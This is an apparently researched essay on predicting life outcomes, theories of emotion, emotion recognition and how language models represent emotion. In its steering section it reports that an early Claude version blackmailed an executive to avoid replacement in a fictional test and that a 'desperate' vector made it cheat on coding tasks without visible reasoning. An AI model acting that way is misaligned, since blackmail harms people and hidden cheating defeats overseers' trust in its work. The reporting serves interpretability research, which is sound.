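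The contestants had 12,942 pieces of information about each child, known as features, and the actual grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The organisers then scored the predictions on other children by

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average for everyone)

The best model scored 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect score. The score is based on squared errors, so the model's typical miss was √0.81, or 90%, of what it would have been if the model had predicted the same grade for every child.

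Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, wanted to know why. They began by splitting the error in two. Let *X* be everything in a child's record, *Y* her actual grade and *f*(*X*) the model's prediction. Then

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

The left-hand side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which arises because children with identical records get different grades. The second is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for children with that record.

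If four girls have identical records but grades of 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 and 1.6, the best prediction for each is their average, 2.8, which leaves an average squared error of 0.56. A model that predicts 3.0 adds a learning error of 0.04, for a total of 0.60. A better algorithm could remove the 0.04, but reducing the 0.56 would require different records, such as ones that distinguished the girl with 1.6 from the others.

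"Irreducible" therefore means irreducible with this record. Recording more may help, but it also makes learning harder, because every new feature multiplies the number of possible kinds of children. Even if each of the 12,942 features were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 kinds, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so a model has to estimate the average grade for kinds of children that are not in its training data.

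### What the children's records missed

Lundberg and colleagues then visited 40 of the families and conducted 114 interviews with 73 people. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much higher or lower than the best model predicted. The main interviewer did not know the children's predicted or actual grades, to avoid looking for a story that would fit them.

Bella had a happy early childhood with married, employed parents. Then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella was left more or less without parents, began fighting at school, struggled in class and eventually dropped out. All of this happened after the survey at age 9, so it couldn't have been in her record.

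The event that mattered for Charles was much smaller. He attended an online school, usually from the family dining room, where his parents could see him. During the one term whose grades the survey recorded, he worked in the basement and often played video games there. The model predicted a GPA of 3.15, but he got 1.75. His mother then said "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered.

Nobody had asked about some circumstances that already existed when Lola was small. Her mother was involved in illegal activities for a time, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance, as well as an address that got her into a better school, and later converted their basement so that she and her mother could move in. The model predicted 3.04 for Lola, but she got 3.75.

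The survey did ask Hennessey, at age 9, how close she felt to her mother, and she chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. She told the interviewers that her mother had "blatantly ignored" her, that they fought physically, and that her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Once, after her mother warned her that she might not live very long, Hennessey sat shaking and crying at school, where the staff did not know what was wrong. On this question, the data recorded the same answer for her as for every other child who chose that option. The model predicted 2.71 and she got 1.25.

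Lundberg and colleagues looked for questions that the survey should have included, but they didn't find a short list that would have helped much, because the things that mattered were too varied. One boy's landlord had built a gym in the basement because the boy loved fitness, and a wealthy family from another state had mentored another child.

People also tell these stories in hindsight, when they can find a reason for almost any set of grades. Lundberg and colleagues say only that the events may have caused the surprising results. Another girl whose father died might have worked harder at school, and her relatives would have found that just as understandable.

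Failing to predict Bella's grades does not by itself show that the model failed to understand her. A wise aunt who knew Bella well at 9 could not have foreseen the death either, but she would have understood the fights at school once she heard about it. The model had no access to that information. A fairer test of a machine's understanding would be to tell it about the death and ask it to explain the change in her.

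### Predicting births

Two preprints from the autumn of 2026 show how well people's lives can currently be predicted. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models learned from official registers covering the whole population, with data on work, income, housing and family ties going back to 1995. Others learned from a survey that also asked people about their health, values and relationships, and whether they intended to have children.

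The registers are close to a pure record of behaviour, and the survey adds people's own accounts, so there is a rare chance to compare the two kinds of data. The registers provided about four million people to learn from, while the survey provided 987 whose outcomes were known.

| | Best register model | Best survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actual parents it identified | 64% | 66% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child | 55% | 91% |
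| F1 score | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages, *a* and *b*, as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), and perfect predictions score 1. The survey and register scores aren't directly comparable, because 22% of the people in the survey had a child, compared with 15% of those in the registers. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey score fell to 0.63, and the register score was within its margin of error. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model's errors were smaller.

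Much of the survey's predictive power came from the questions about whether people intended to have a child and when. A simple model using only these answers scored 0.64, and most of the contestants' models did not beat it. When Sivak and colleagues removed these answers from two strong models, performance dropped substantially, and the other survey questions couldn't make up for the loss.

A woman's statement that she wants a baby in the next two years can improve a model's forecast of whether she will have one. She has already considered her relationship, her flat, her job and how tired she is, including details that tax records don't contain, and her answer reflects all of this. But it doesn't explain why she would have a child, so the model can predict her behaviour better without understanding what a child would mean to her.

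Larger samples and newer methods helped little. The register model improved only marginally once the sample passed about 100,000 people. A language model fine-tuned on life histories written as text scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional method based on decision trees.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the prediction error was due to biological chance. They simulated a population in which people who had a partner and wanted a child started trying at once and never changed their minds. Even then, some people took more than three years to conceive, and some pregnancies and some contraception failed. A model given everyone's age, partnership status and intentions scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a simulated version of the survey. The true limit is probably lower, since real people change their minds or split up. The gap between 0.76 and that limit comes from some mixture of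 missing information, imperfect methods and other kinds of luck, and nobody yet knows the proportions.

### Predicting 484 other outcomes

Births and school grades might be unusually hard to predict. To check this, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) returned to the children of the Fragile Families Challenge in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*. They used data up to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

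The median *R*² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average for everyone. Cantrell and colleagues also compared each chosen model with one that used only one feature, and the median gain was 0.01.

The outcomes they could predict were mostly ones that persist. Scores were 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for height and 0.53 for household income. A simple model using only the child's sex and height for age at 9 predicted height about as well as the winner did. Outcomes about parents were easier to predict (median score 0.11) than outcomes about the teenagers themselves (0.02). This may be because adults' lives are more settled, but the study can't establish that.

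These results come from half the sample, and the team plans to repeat the analysis on the other half. The forecasts were also for six years ahead. Welfare agencies that use predictive models often forecast only weeks or months ahead and have records on many more people, so their forecasts could be more accurate. They could also be less accurate, because administrative records usually contain less about each person.

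Most of this survey consists of people's answers to questions, which complicates the simple claim that asking people is better than watching them. The Dutch question about children worked because it asked people about something they were planning and could partly control. A nine-year-old can't report what her grades will be at 15, and a box marked "not very close" records little of what she could report.

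### Essays by eleven-year-olds

Free writing keeps more information about a person. In 1969, researchers following British children born in 1958 asked them, at age 11, to write a short essay imagining their lives at 25. Tobias Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment*, used language models to predict the children's cognitive ability and later education from these essays. The accuracy was close to or better than that of predictions from genetic data or teachers' assessments.

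This success shows that the poor results from the American survey are not a general limit on predicting from childhood data, but it doesn't contradict them. Cognitive ability and final level of education are fairly stable or build up over many years, so one bad term in the basement hardly affects them. Cantrell and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction, as scales that combined several answers were easier to predict than other outcomes, with a median *R*² of 0.06 compared with 0.02.

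It is less clear that the essays succeeded as testimony. Suppose a girl imagines being a veterinary surgeon at 25. Her hopes are testimony, but the essay is also a sample of her schoolwork. A system could learn a good deal about her future education from her correct spelling of "veterinary", without using her hopes at all. It would then be treating the essay as behaviour.

Researchers could separate what each child said from how well she wrote by having somebody rewrite every essay in the same plain style. If the predictions remained accurate, they would depend on the content. Even then, education and cognitive ability may be the wrong outcomes for testing whether a system has understood a child. An essay by Hennessey might have described what it was like at home, which the four-option question could not record, but a system that only had to predict her exam results could have learned to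 ignore that description and use her spelling mistakes instead.

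## What an emotion is, and whether a face or voice shows it

Colin's brother once walked out of his own birthday dinner because the soup was slow. When the vicar calls him a patient man at his funeral, Colin laughs out loud. A system that labelled Colin "happy" would probably be wrong, but explaining why requires some account of what an emotion is, and psychologists and philosophers have proposed at least four.

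### Four accounts of emotion

In 1884 the psychologist William James proposed that perceiving an event changes the body directly, and that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur is the emotion" (quoted in Vaidya, 2024, *Can machines have emotions?*). On this view, Colin's sadness is his feeling of changes such as his throat tightening, whereas most people would suppose that the sadness comes first and tightens his throat. James limited the claim to emotions with a distinct bodily expression. His best argument was that if we imagine grief without the tears, the tight throat and the ache in the chest, only a cold judgement remains.

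The neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose work on patients with brain injuries Picard drew on, later revised the theory. He argued that the bodily changes are the emotion, and the feeling is the brain's perception of them. On either version, Colin may be grieving while he laughs, if he feels grief in his chest and stomach. A machine would need a body, or something that does the same job, and would have to feel what was happening in it.

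It is hard to say which bodily changes belong to which emotion, which is a problem for feeling theories. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reported that sweating can increase, decrease or stay the same when people are angry, and that it also increases in other emotions. They accept that existing instruments may be too crude to detect a pattern.

According to the theory of basic emotions, each basic emotion has a typical facial expression. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* recounts that Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen began in the 1960s to test Charles Darwin's idea that facial expressions of emotion are universal. They proposed typical expressions for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Their best argument was that people from very different cultures largely agree about which face goes with which emotion.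 In one of Ekman's studies, Fore villagers in Papua New Guinea showed how they would look if they were the person in a story, and American students chose the emotion from six words. The students correctly identified 73% of the happy faces, 68% of the sad ones, 51% of the angry ones and 46% of the disgusted ones, but only 27% of the surprised ones and 18% of the fearful ones. Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

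Supporters of the theory don't expect everyone to make the typical face every time. *When You're Smiling* explains that they attribute the variation to other processes, such as local rules about which emotions people may display, or efforts to suppress an expression. Colin's laugh could therefore show real happiness or cover sadness, and a basic-emotion theorist might check whether the inner ends of his eyebrows had risen. This theory is the most encouraging one for makers of emotion recognisers, because it gives them expressions to detect with a camera. It offers less to anyone hoping to build a machine that has emotions, since it concerns responses that evolved in animals.

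Appraisal theorists, such as Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer, hold that having an emotion involves evaluating an event against one's concerns. At his brother's funeral, Colin may be grieving and amused at once, because he has lost somebody he loved and the vicar has just said something absurd about him. The undertaker hears the same words and feels neither. The best argument for the theory is that emotions change with people's beliefs. If Colin learned that the hospital had made a mistake and his brother was alive, his grief would end even though his heart was still pounding.

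In *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) apply this theory to faces. Particular evaluations produce particular movements, which combine into an expression. Observers guess the evaluations from the movements before they name an emotion. To do this well for Colin, a machine would have to know what he cares about, and no photograph of him shows that. Having an emotion looks easier for a machine on this theory than on James's, because a program can evaluate events against goals without a body. But somebody would still have to show that the program's goals matter to it in the way Colin's brother matters to him.

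Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the 2019 review, defends the theory of constructed emotion. In her view, the brain makes an emotion by interpreting bodily sensations in a situation, using concepts learned from experience and culture. The same tight chest could become part of grief, nervousness or amusement. Her best argument is that instances of the same emotion vary so much. Siegel et al. (2018) list occasions for anger that include an unfaithful partner and overcooked fish, and there is little reason to expect the same heart rate or facial expression in both.

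Studies of small societies partly support Barrett's view. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed, gasping face that Ekman assigned to fear as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania. If Barrett is right, Colin's face does not contain his emotion, so a better camera would not find it there. A language model might learn the concept of grief from text, but it would have no bodily sensations, such as a tight chest, to interpret with that concept.

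### The argument that machines cannot have emotions

Jefferson's remark that no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused suggests a short argument: emotions involve feeling, machines can't feel, so machines can't have emotions. Vaidya calls this the naïve argument, and also sets out a longer version:

1. Nothing can have emotions unless it is able to feel.
2. Nothing can feel unless it is able to be conscious.
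3. No machine is able to be conscious.
4. Therefore no machine can feel.
5. Therefore no machine can have emotions.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an opponent has to reject one of them. Many would reject the third, since there is no settled test for consciousness. Vaidya instead attacks the first, using anger as his example. He quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that anger requires me to believe that somebody willingly did significant damage to me or someone close to me, and that it would be right to punish them.

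Suppose Colin thinks a surgeon's recklessness killed his brother. Before the funeral he breathes slowly until his heart is steady and the hot feeling has gone, and on Monday he files a complaint. Vaidya would say he was angry the whole time. If anger can persist without its usual feeling or bodily changes, neither is essential to it, and only a judgement remains. On this view, a machine that could make such a judgement could be angry.

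One reply is that Colin went through several different angers as he calmed down, each with its own feeling. Vaidya answers that this would mean a new kind of anger for every small drop in heart rate, even when Colin noticed no difference. Another reply is that anger without any feeling is absurd, but Vaidya simply accepts that it is possible. He also holds that people who feel afraid of falling from a bridge they know to be safe have the feelings that usually go with fear, but not fear itself, though most of them would disagree.

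Vaidya also has to show that a machine could make judgements without being phenomenally conscious. He takes the term from the philosopher Ned Block, who calls a state phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and access-conscious if it is available for reasoning and controlling action. A self-driving car can represent a pedestrian as a probability and brake, though there is nothing it is like for the car to do so. Vaidya expects machines to gain general intelligence, and with it access consciousness and the ability to make the judgements anger needs. But he thinks rage and compassion require feeling, so machines couldn't have them.

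The objection has two weaknesses. In twenty years Colin may still believe everything on Nussbaum's list and no longer be angry, so the beliefs don't seem to be enough for anger. Also, the first premise requires only a *capacity* to feel, which Colin kept in church while he used his breathing to hold the feeling down. His case shows that anger can continue for a while without being felt, but not that something incapable of feeling could be angry. Vaidya acknowledges that anyone who takes all emotions to be feelings can reject his conclusion, and he says he aimed only to show that the naïve argument needs examination. An appraisal theorist has a more direct reason to reject the first premise, because appraisal theory explains emotions mainly in terms of evaluation.

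Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that machines cannot have emotions, which is different from being unable to represent other people's emotions. A toddler has plenty of emotions but represents other people's poorly. Researchers at Anthropic have found representations of emotion concepts in the company's language model Claude, without claiming that Claude feels anything. To conclude that machines cannot understand Colin because they cannot feel, a critic would also need the premise that nobody can understand a feeling they have never had.

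### How emotion recognisers are trained

An emotion recogniser learns from labelled examples and doesn't need to feel emotions itself. Its developers collect clips of people's faces and voices and usually pay annotators to label them. Some annotators choose a word such as "sad". Others rate valence, from negative to positive, and activation, from calm to excited. The developers combine several annotators' answers into one label for each clip, then train a network by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. They test it on clips they held back, which the same kind of annotator has labelled. MSP-Podcast, a widely used collection, contains 151,654 labelled stretches of speech by 2,172 people.

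*The Emotion-Memory Link (2025)* notes that using observers is convenient because they judge from outward behaviour, as the system will have to. But suppose three annotators who don't know Colin watch four seconds of him laughing and all write "happy". The system learns to label faces like his "happy", and when it labels a similar clip that way, the test counts the answer as correct. A high accuracy score may therefore show only that the system agrees with the annotators.

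*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception (2026)* separates four things a label might record: what the writer of a message feels, what she expresses, what a reader thinks she feels, and what the reader feels in response. All four can differ. At a funeral, for example, a grieving man might express amusement, and his aunt might think he is drunk and feel furious.

### How often people scowl when they are angry

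A system that works from faces has to detect which muscles moved and then infer an emotion from those movements. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2019, computers detecting the movements agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time in the laboratory, but their accuracy fell below 83% on pictures from everyday life. Better software can improve detection, but it can't improve the inference much if people who feel the same emotion move their faces differently.

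The review drew on an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett told The Times that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry (*Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions*, 2019). Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35%, which includes partial scowls.

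People also scowl when they aren't angry, and most studies don't report how often. If anger is rare, most scowls can have other causes. Suppose an office worker is angry in 40 of 1,000 moments and scowls in a quarter of those, which makes 10 angry scowls. If the worker also scowls in 5% of the other 960 moments, that adds 48 more. Only 10 of the 58 scowls, or 17%, would come from anger. Even if the worker always scowled when angry, the figure would be 40 out of 88, still less than half.

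In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled in a way that wrinkled the corners of their eyes, which some psychologists regard as a sign of real happiness. Whether a winner was interacting with an audience predicted this kind of smile better than how happy he later said he was.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found that co-occurrence between an emotion and its full predicted expression averaged 0.13, or 0.23 with partial expressions included. The correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it averaged 0.30. They concluded that the six basic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) defended basic emotions in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*. They argued that the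 association was as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and would have been larger if the analysis had counted amusement as happiness and included studies that compared the same person at different moments.

Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected. But its square is 0.09, so the expression accounts for about 9% of the variation in what people say they feel, and a manager who wants to know whether one particular employee is angry needs far more than that. Nor does it help the manager to say that people often hide their emotions, since the camera sees only the face they chose to show. (The European Union has since banned some uses of emotion recognition, including most uses at work.)

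### Comparing machine labels with people's own reports

Several recent studies have asked people what they felt and compared their answers with a machine's labels. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents (2026)* describes a module that classified people's facial expressions as they talked to a conversational agent. On the eight occasions when users reported "attention", it labelled five as disgust. When they reported calm, its labels were mostly anger, disgust or sadness. The numbers are tiny, but the mistake is plausible because people concentrating on a machine tend to look serious.

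Knowing the situation changes how people read a face. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, people rated photographs of actors differently once they had read the scenes the actors were playing. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused (2026)* used a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, to describe people's emotions during object handovers with a robot, based on their faces, their posture and the scene. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the model's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.860 to those of outside annotators, but only 0.693 to people's own reports in a second study.

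This drop comes from a comparison between two studies, and participants gave their reports after the handover, which they may have misremembered. It still suggests that context made the model a good observer but not as good at identifying what people felt. If such a model could see the coffin, it might reasonably change Colin's label from "happy" to "grieving", but it would also do this for a cousin who disliked the dead man and really was enjoying himself.

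Voices give the clearest evidence about where the gap comes from. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' labels from MSP-Podcast and tested them on MuSE, a collection of 273 monologues whose speakers rated their own emotions straight after talking. They scored agreement between two sets of ratings, *x* and *y*, with the concordance correlation coefficient:

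CCC = 2 × covariance(*x*, *y*) / [variance(*x*) + variance(*y*) + (mean(*x*) − mean(*y*))²]

A score of 1 means the ratings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the CCC is lower when a model's ratings are consistently too high. If both sets of ratings have a variance of 0.04 and the model rates everybody 0.2 above their own rating, the correlation is 1 but the CCC is 0.08/0.12, or 0.67.

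| MuSE monologues | Activation | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Voice model and observers | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Voice model and speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Text model and observers | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Text model and speakers | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Observers and speakers | −0.04 | 0.30 |

The voice model could tell how excited a speaker sounded to other people, but this revealed almost nothing about how excited the speaker felt. Human observers did no better (bottom row), so a model that copied them perfectly would also have copied their mistakes. Further training on self-reports from a different collection, in which actors rated recordings of themselves, barely changed the text model's valence score and reduced the voice model's to 0.04. Those actors had agreed with outside observers much more closely (0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence), probably because they rated themselves while watching the recordings,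 as an observer would.

The models did much better when people talked about things that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, score each passage from 1 to 5 for its significance to the speaker. The same model's estimates of valence had a CCC with the speakers' own ratings of 0.8 on passages that scored 5, 0.49 on those that scored 4, and close to zero on those that scored 1 or 2. Colin's speech about his brother might therefore be far easier for a model to read than his small talk in the car park.

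That result needs some caution because the language model both chose the significant passages and predicted the feelings in them, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its scores by hand, for obvious errors. The model may have given high scores to passages in which speakers more or less said how they felt. Valence is also a coarse measure, since a model can correctly predict that Colin feels bad without being able to tell grief from guilt.

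*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used finer categories. In the study, 123 people submitted a total of 729 of their own social media posts and labelled each with any of 27 emotions, or "neutral". The researchers also collected labels for each post from three strangers who matched the author's age group, gender and race, three who differed on at least two of these, and five language models released in 2023 and 2024.

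| | Share of the author's labels found | Share of labels given that were right | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 50% | 38% | 0.40 |
| Similar strangers | 29% | 38% | 0.32 |
| Other strangers | 24% | 36% | 0.28 |

These are averages across the emotions, and for grief and sadness the similar strangers did as well as the language models or better. The models scored higher overall than both groups of people because they found more of the authors' emotions, but their labels were no more likely to be right than those of similar strangers. Newer models may score higher, but a short post often leaves out information that anyone would need to identify its author's emotions.

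Li and colleagues asked people which emotions they believed their own post *expressed*, which may differ from what they felt. Somebody who posts a cheerful holiday photograph during a miserable week could honestly tick "joy". Like other testimony, self-reports can also be unreliable. People with alexithymia have great difficulty putting their emotions into words, and Colin may have no idea why he laughed.

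A list of labels can also leave out the right answer. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz (2025)* analysed customer-service conversations in which both the participants and outside annotators labelled the participants' emotions. The participants occasionally chose "label not found", but the annotators never did, so a recogniser trained only on the annotators' labels would have had no examples of emotions that the list didn't cover.

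## How language models represent emotion

A paragraph about Colin, his brother and the vicar gives a language model the circumstances that a four-second clip of Colin's laugh leaves out. Psychologists have tested how well models judge emotions in written scenes like this one. Other researchers have examined the numbers a model computes as it processes such scenes.

### Emotional intelligence tests

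Some tests of emotional intelligence have right and wrong answers. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of them to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, and described the results in *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*. On average, the models got 81% of the answers right and people got 56%.

One question concerns Alex, who suddenly feels afraid while walking home from work. The test-taker has to choose the most likely cause from forgetting the office keys, hearing laughter, seeing a barking dog behind a fence, or hearing footsteps in a dark alley, which is the right answer. Alex is fictional, so nobody could ask Alex what caused the fear. Test writers usually decide the right answers by applying a theory of emotion or consulting experts, and most readers would agree with them here. But someone who has been bitten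 by a dog might sincerely choose the dog and be marked wrong.

A high score therefore shows that a model can identify what people typically feel in a given situation. Li and colleagues found, using social media posts, that it is harder to identify what a particular person feels.

The questions may also have been in some of the models' training data, since one of the tests dates from 2008. Memorization is unlikely to explain the results fully, because Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test. In five studies with 467 people, the new versions were about as difficult as the originals, and participants rated them equally clear and realistic.

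### A harder test

In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 480 questions to nine models released in 2025, in both English and Chinese. Language models drafted many of the questions, and psychologists rewrote and checked them. Three hundred of the questions had a right answer, and in most of those the model had to pick from a list of 62 emotions.

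Some questions described an emotion openly, while others involved somebody hiding one. In one question about a hidden emotion, Mary catches her husband deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend, and he claims he was only clearing his phone's memory. She says, "Oh, I see," and asks whether he would like her to keep out of the way. The psychologists answered that Mary felt dissatisfaction or anger.

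The table gives English results for four of the models. The last column is a rating of their replies to upset users, where higher is better.

| | Open emotion | Hidden emotion | All questions with right answers | Conversation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 38% | 57% | 1,041 |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 32% | 54% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 33% | 53% | 1,079 |
| Kimi K2 | 48% | 23% | 47% | 1,263 |

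All nine models did worse on hidden emotions than on open ones, in both languages. This is a weakness in a system that might have to answer someone who writes "I'm fine" when they are not. The scores are lower than the 81% on the older tests, but choosing among 62 emotions is much harder than choosing among four causes, and no human scores are available for comparison. The list includes dissatisfaction, annoyance, irritability and resentment, so a model could understand Mary quite well and still pick the wrong word.

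Some of the right answers are debatable too. In one question, a bride asks the best man whether he has noticed anything unusual. He has seen the groom behaving promiscuously at the bachelor party, but doesn't know what the couple have agreed. The psychologists' correct answer was to advise postponing the wedding if she still had serious doubts. They counted telling her to ask the groom as wrong, though many sensible people would do that.

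For the conversation ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the models' replies in pairs, with the models' names hidden. GPT-5 came last in Chinese and eighth in English, where it won 1.4% of its decided comparisons with Kimi K2. In one conversation, a user had taken the day off to cook an anniversary dinner, but her husband came home late without a gift. The week before, he had reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. The reply from Doubao, a Chinese model, addressed that contrast. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of solutions.

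Gemini was both a judge and one of the nine contestants, and it was instructed to mark down long replies. Its judgements of naturalness agreed only moderately with those of three psychologists (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The ratings therefore show which replies to invented distressed users came closest to the psychologists' idea of a good answer. Even so, being able to pick the right emotion from a list clearly doesn't guarantee a reply that suits the person.

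### Stereotypes about men and women

Knowledge of what people typically feel can easily include stereotypes. In a 1976 experiment by Condry and Condry, adults watching the same reactions in an infant tended to describe them as anger if they thought the child was a boy and as fear if they thought it was a girl. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in six language models. They made male and female versions of 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs and had the models choose from 26 emotions for each version.

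Herbert and colleagues' results hardly support their claim of bias. Only 4 of their 155 comparisons between men and women were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 8. But their test ignored the fact that the descriptions came in matched pairs, so it could have missed a small bias.

A 2024 study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did find gender stereotypes when the researchers asked models to play a man or a woman and say what emotion they would feel in a given situation. Models may be more likely to produce stereotypes when playing a man or a woman than when describing one, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

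### How researchers found emotion vectors in Claude

A model could give the right answer about Alex by working out what he is afraid of, or just because "dark alley" and "fear" often appear together. To find out more about the process, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined the inside of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They looked for its representations of emotion in four steps:

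1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, which makes about 205,000 stories in all. The instructions banned the word itself and its direct synonyms.
2. They ran the stories back through Claude and recorded its activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the network passes on to the next. They averaged these over each story, leaving out the opening words, and then over all the stories for the same emotion.
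3. From each emotion's average they subtracted the average across all the emotions. This removed whatever the stories had in common simply because they were stories.
4. They worked out how activations mainly vary across emotionally neutral dialogues, and removed those components as well.

The result is a list of numbers called an emotion vector. Suppose Claude's activations consisted of only three numbers, and there were only two emotions. If the averages were (4, 1, 6) for grief and (2, 5, 8) for joy, the overall average would be (3, 3, 7), and subtracting it from the grief average would leave (1, −2, −1). If neutral dialogues differed mainly in the third number, perhaps because some were more formal than others, the fourth step would set that number to zero, giving a grief vector of (1, −2, 0).

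To measure how strongly a new text activates this vector, researchers multiply each of the text's activations by the matching number in the vector and add the results. A text with activations (5, 1, 9) scores 5 − 2 + 0 = 3, and one with (2, 4, 9) scores 2 − 8 + 0 = −6, so the first is much more grief-like. Real vectors work the same way but are far longer.

### What activates the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues first checked the vectors on texts that were not used to make them. When a user wrote that a dog had died that morning after fourteen years, without naming any emotion, the "sad" vector was highly active just before Claude replied.

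Words like "died" could have caused this by themselves. In a stricter test, the researchers varied only the dose in the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", from safe to lethal. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that as the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Fear-related vocabulary can't explain this change, since the wording stayed the same.

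In another version, the user cheerfully said that he felt great, that all his pain had gone, and that he wanted help getting more Tylenol. The researchers compared versions of this message with doses of 1,000 and 8,000 mg. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two. In the later layers, which combine information from the whole message, the "terrified" vector was much more active for the higher dose.

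In this case, the vector seems to represent the danger the cheerful user is in, and perhaps also the alarm that would suit a reply. It doesn't represent his feelings, because he isn't terrified. A researcher who treated the vectors as a measure of what Claude thinks the user feels would badly misjudge his feelings.

### Steering

These results show that the vectors carry information about emotional situations. To count as representations, they must also help produce Claude's output. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs and observing what changes.

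To measure Claude's stated preferences, researchers wrote 64 activities, had Claude choose between them in pairs, and turned the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583. Activities that strongly activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

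Next, the researchers added a vector while Claude was processing half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a rise of 212 points means that Claude would choose an activity about 77% of the time over one it had previously been equally likely to choose. The vectors therefore affect Claude's choices, though the researchers used large ones, each scaled to half the typical size of the activations.

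Small changes to Claude's activations affected how often it resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. Claude played a company's assistant and learned from emails that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him 22% of the time. Adding a "desperate" vector one-twentieth the typical size of the activations raised this to 72%, and adding an equally small "calm" vector lowered it to zero. Adding either a "happy" or a "sad" vector also reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is positive or negative.

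The "desperate" vector also made Claude more likely to cheat at programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In one such case, its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation. It is similarly hard to infer people's motives from their behaviour, but here the researchers knew which internal state they had changed.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects functional emotions, meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They stress that this does not imply Claude feels anything.

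### Other models

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated part of the study on two much smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They compared the vectors with people's ratings of emotion words for valence and for arousal, the scale from calm to excited. In Claude, the main dimension along which the vectors differed had a correlation of 0.81 with human valence ratings. The best figures for the smaller models were 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma.

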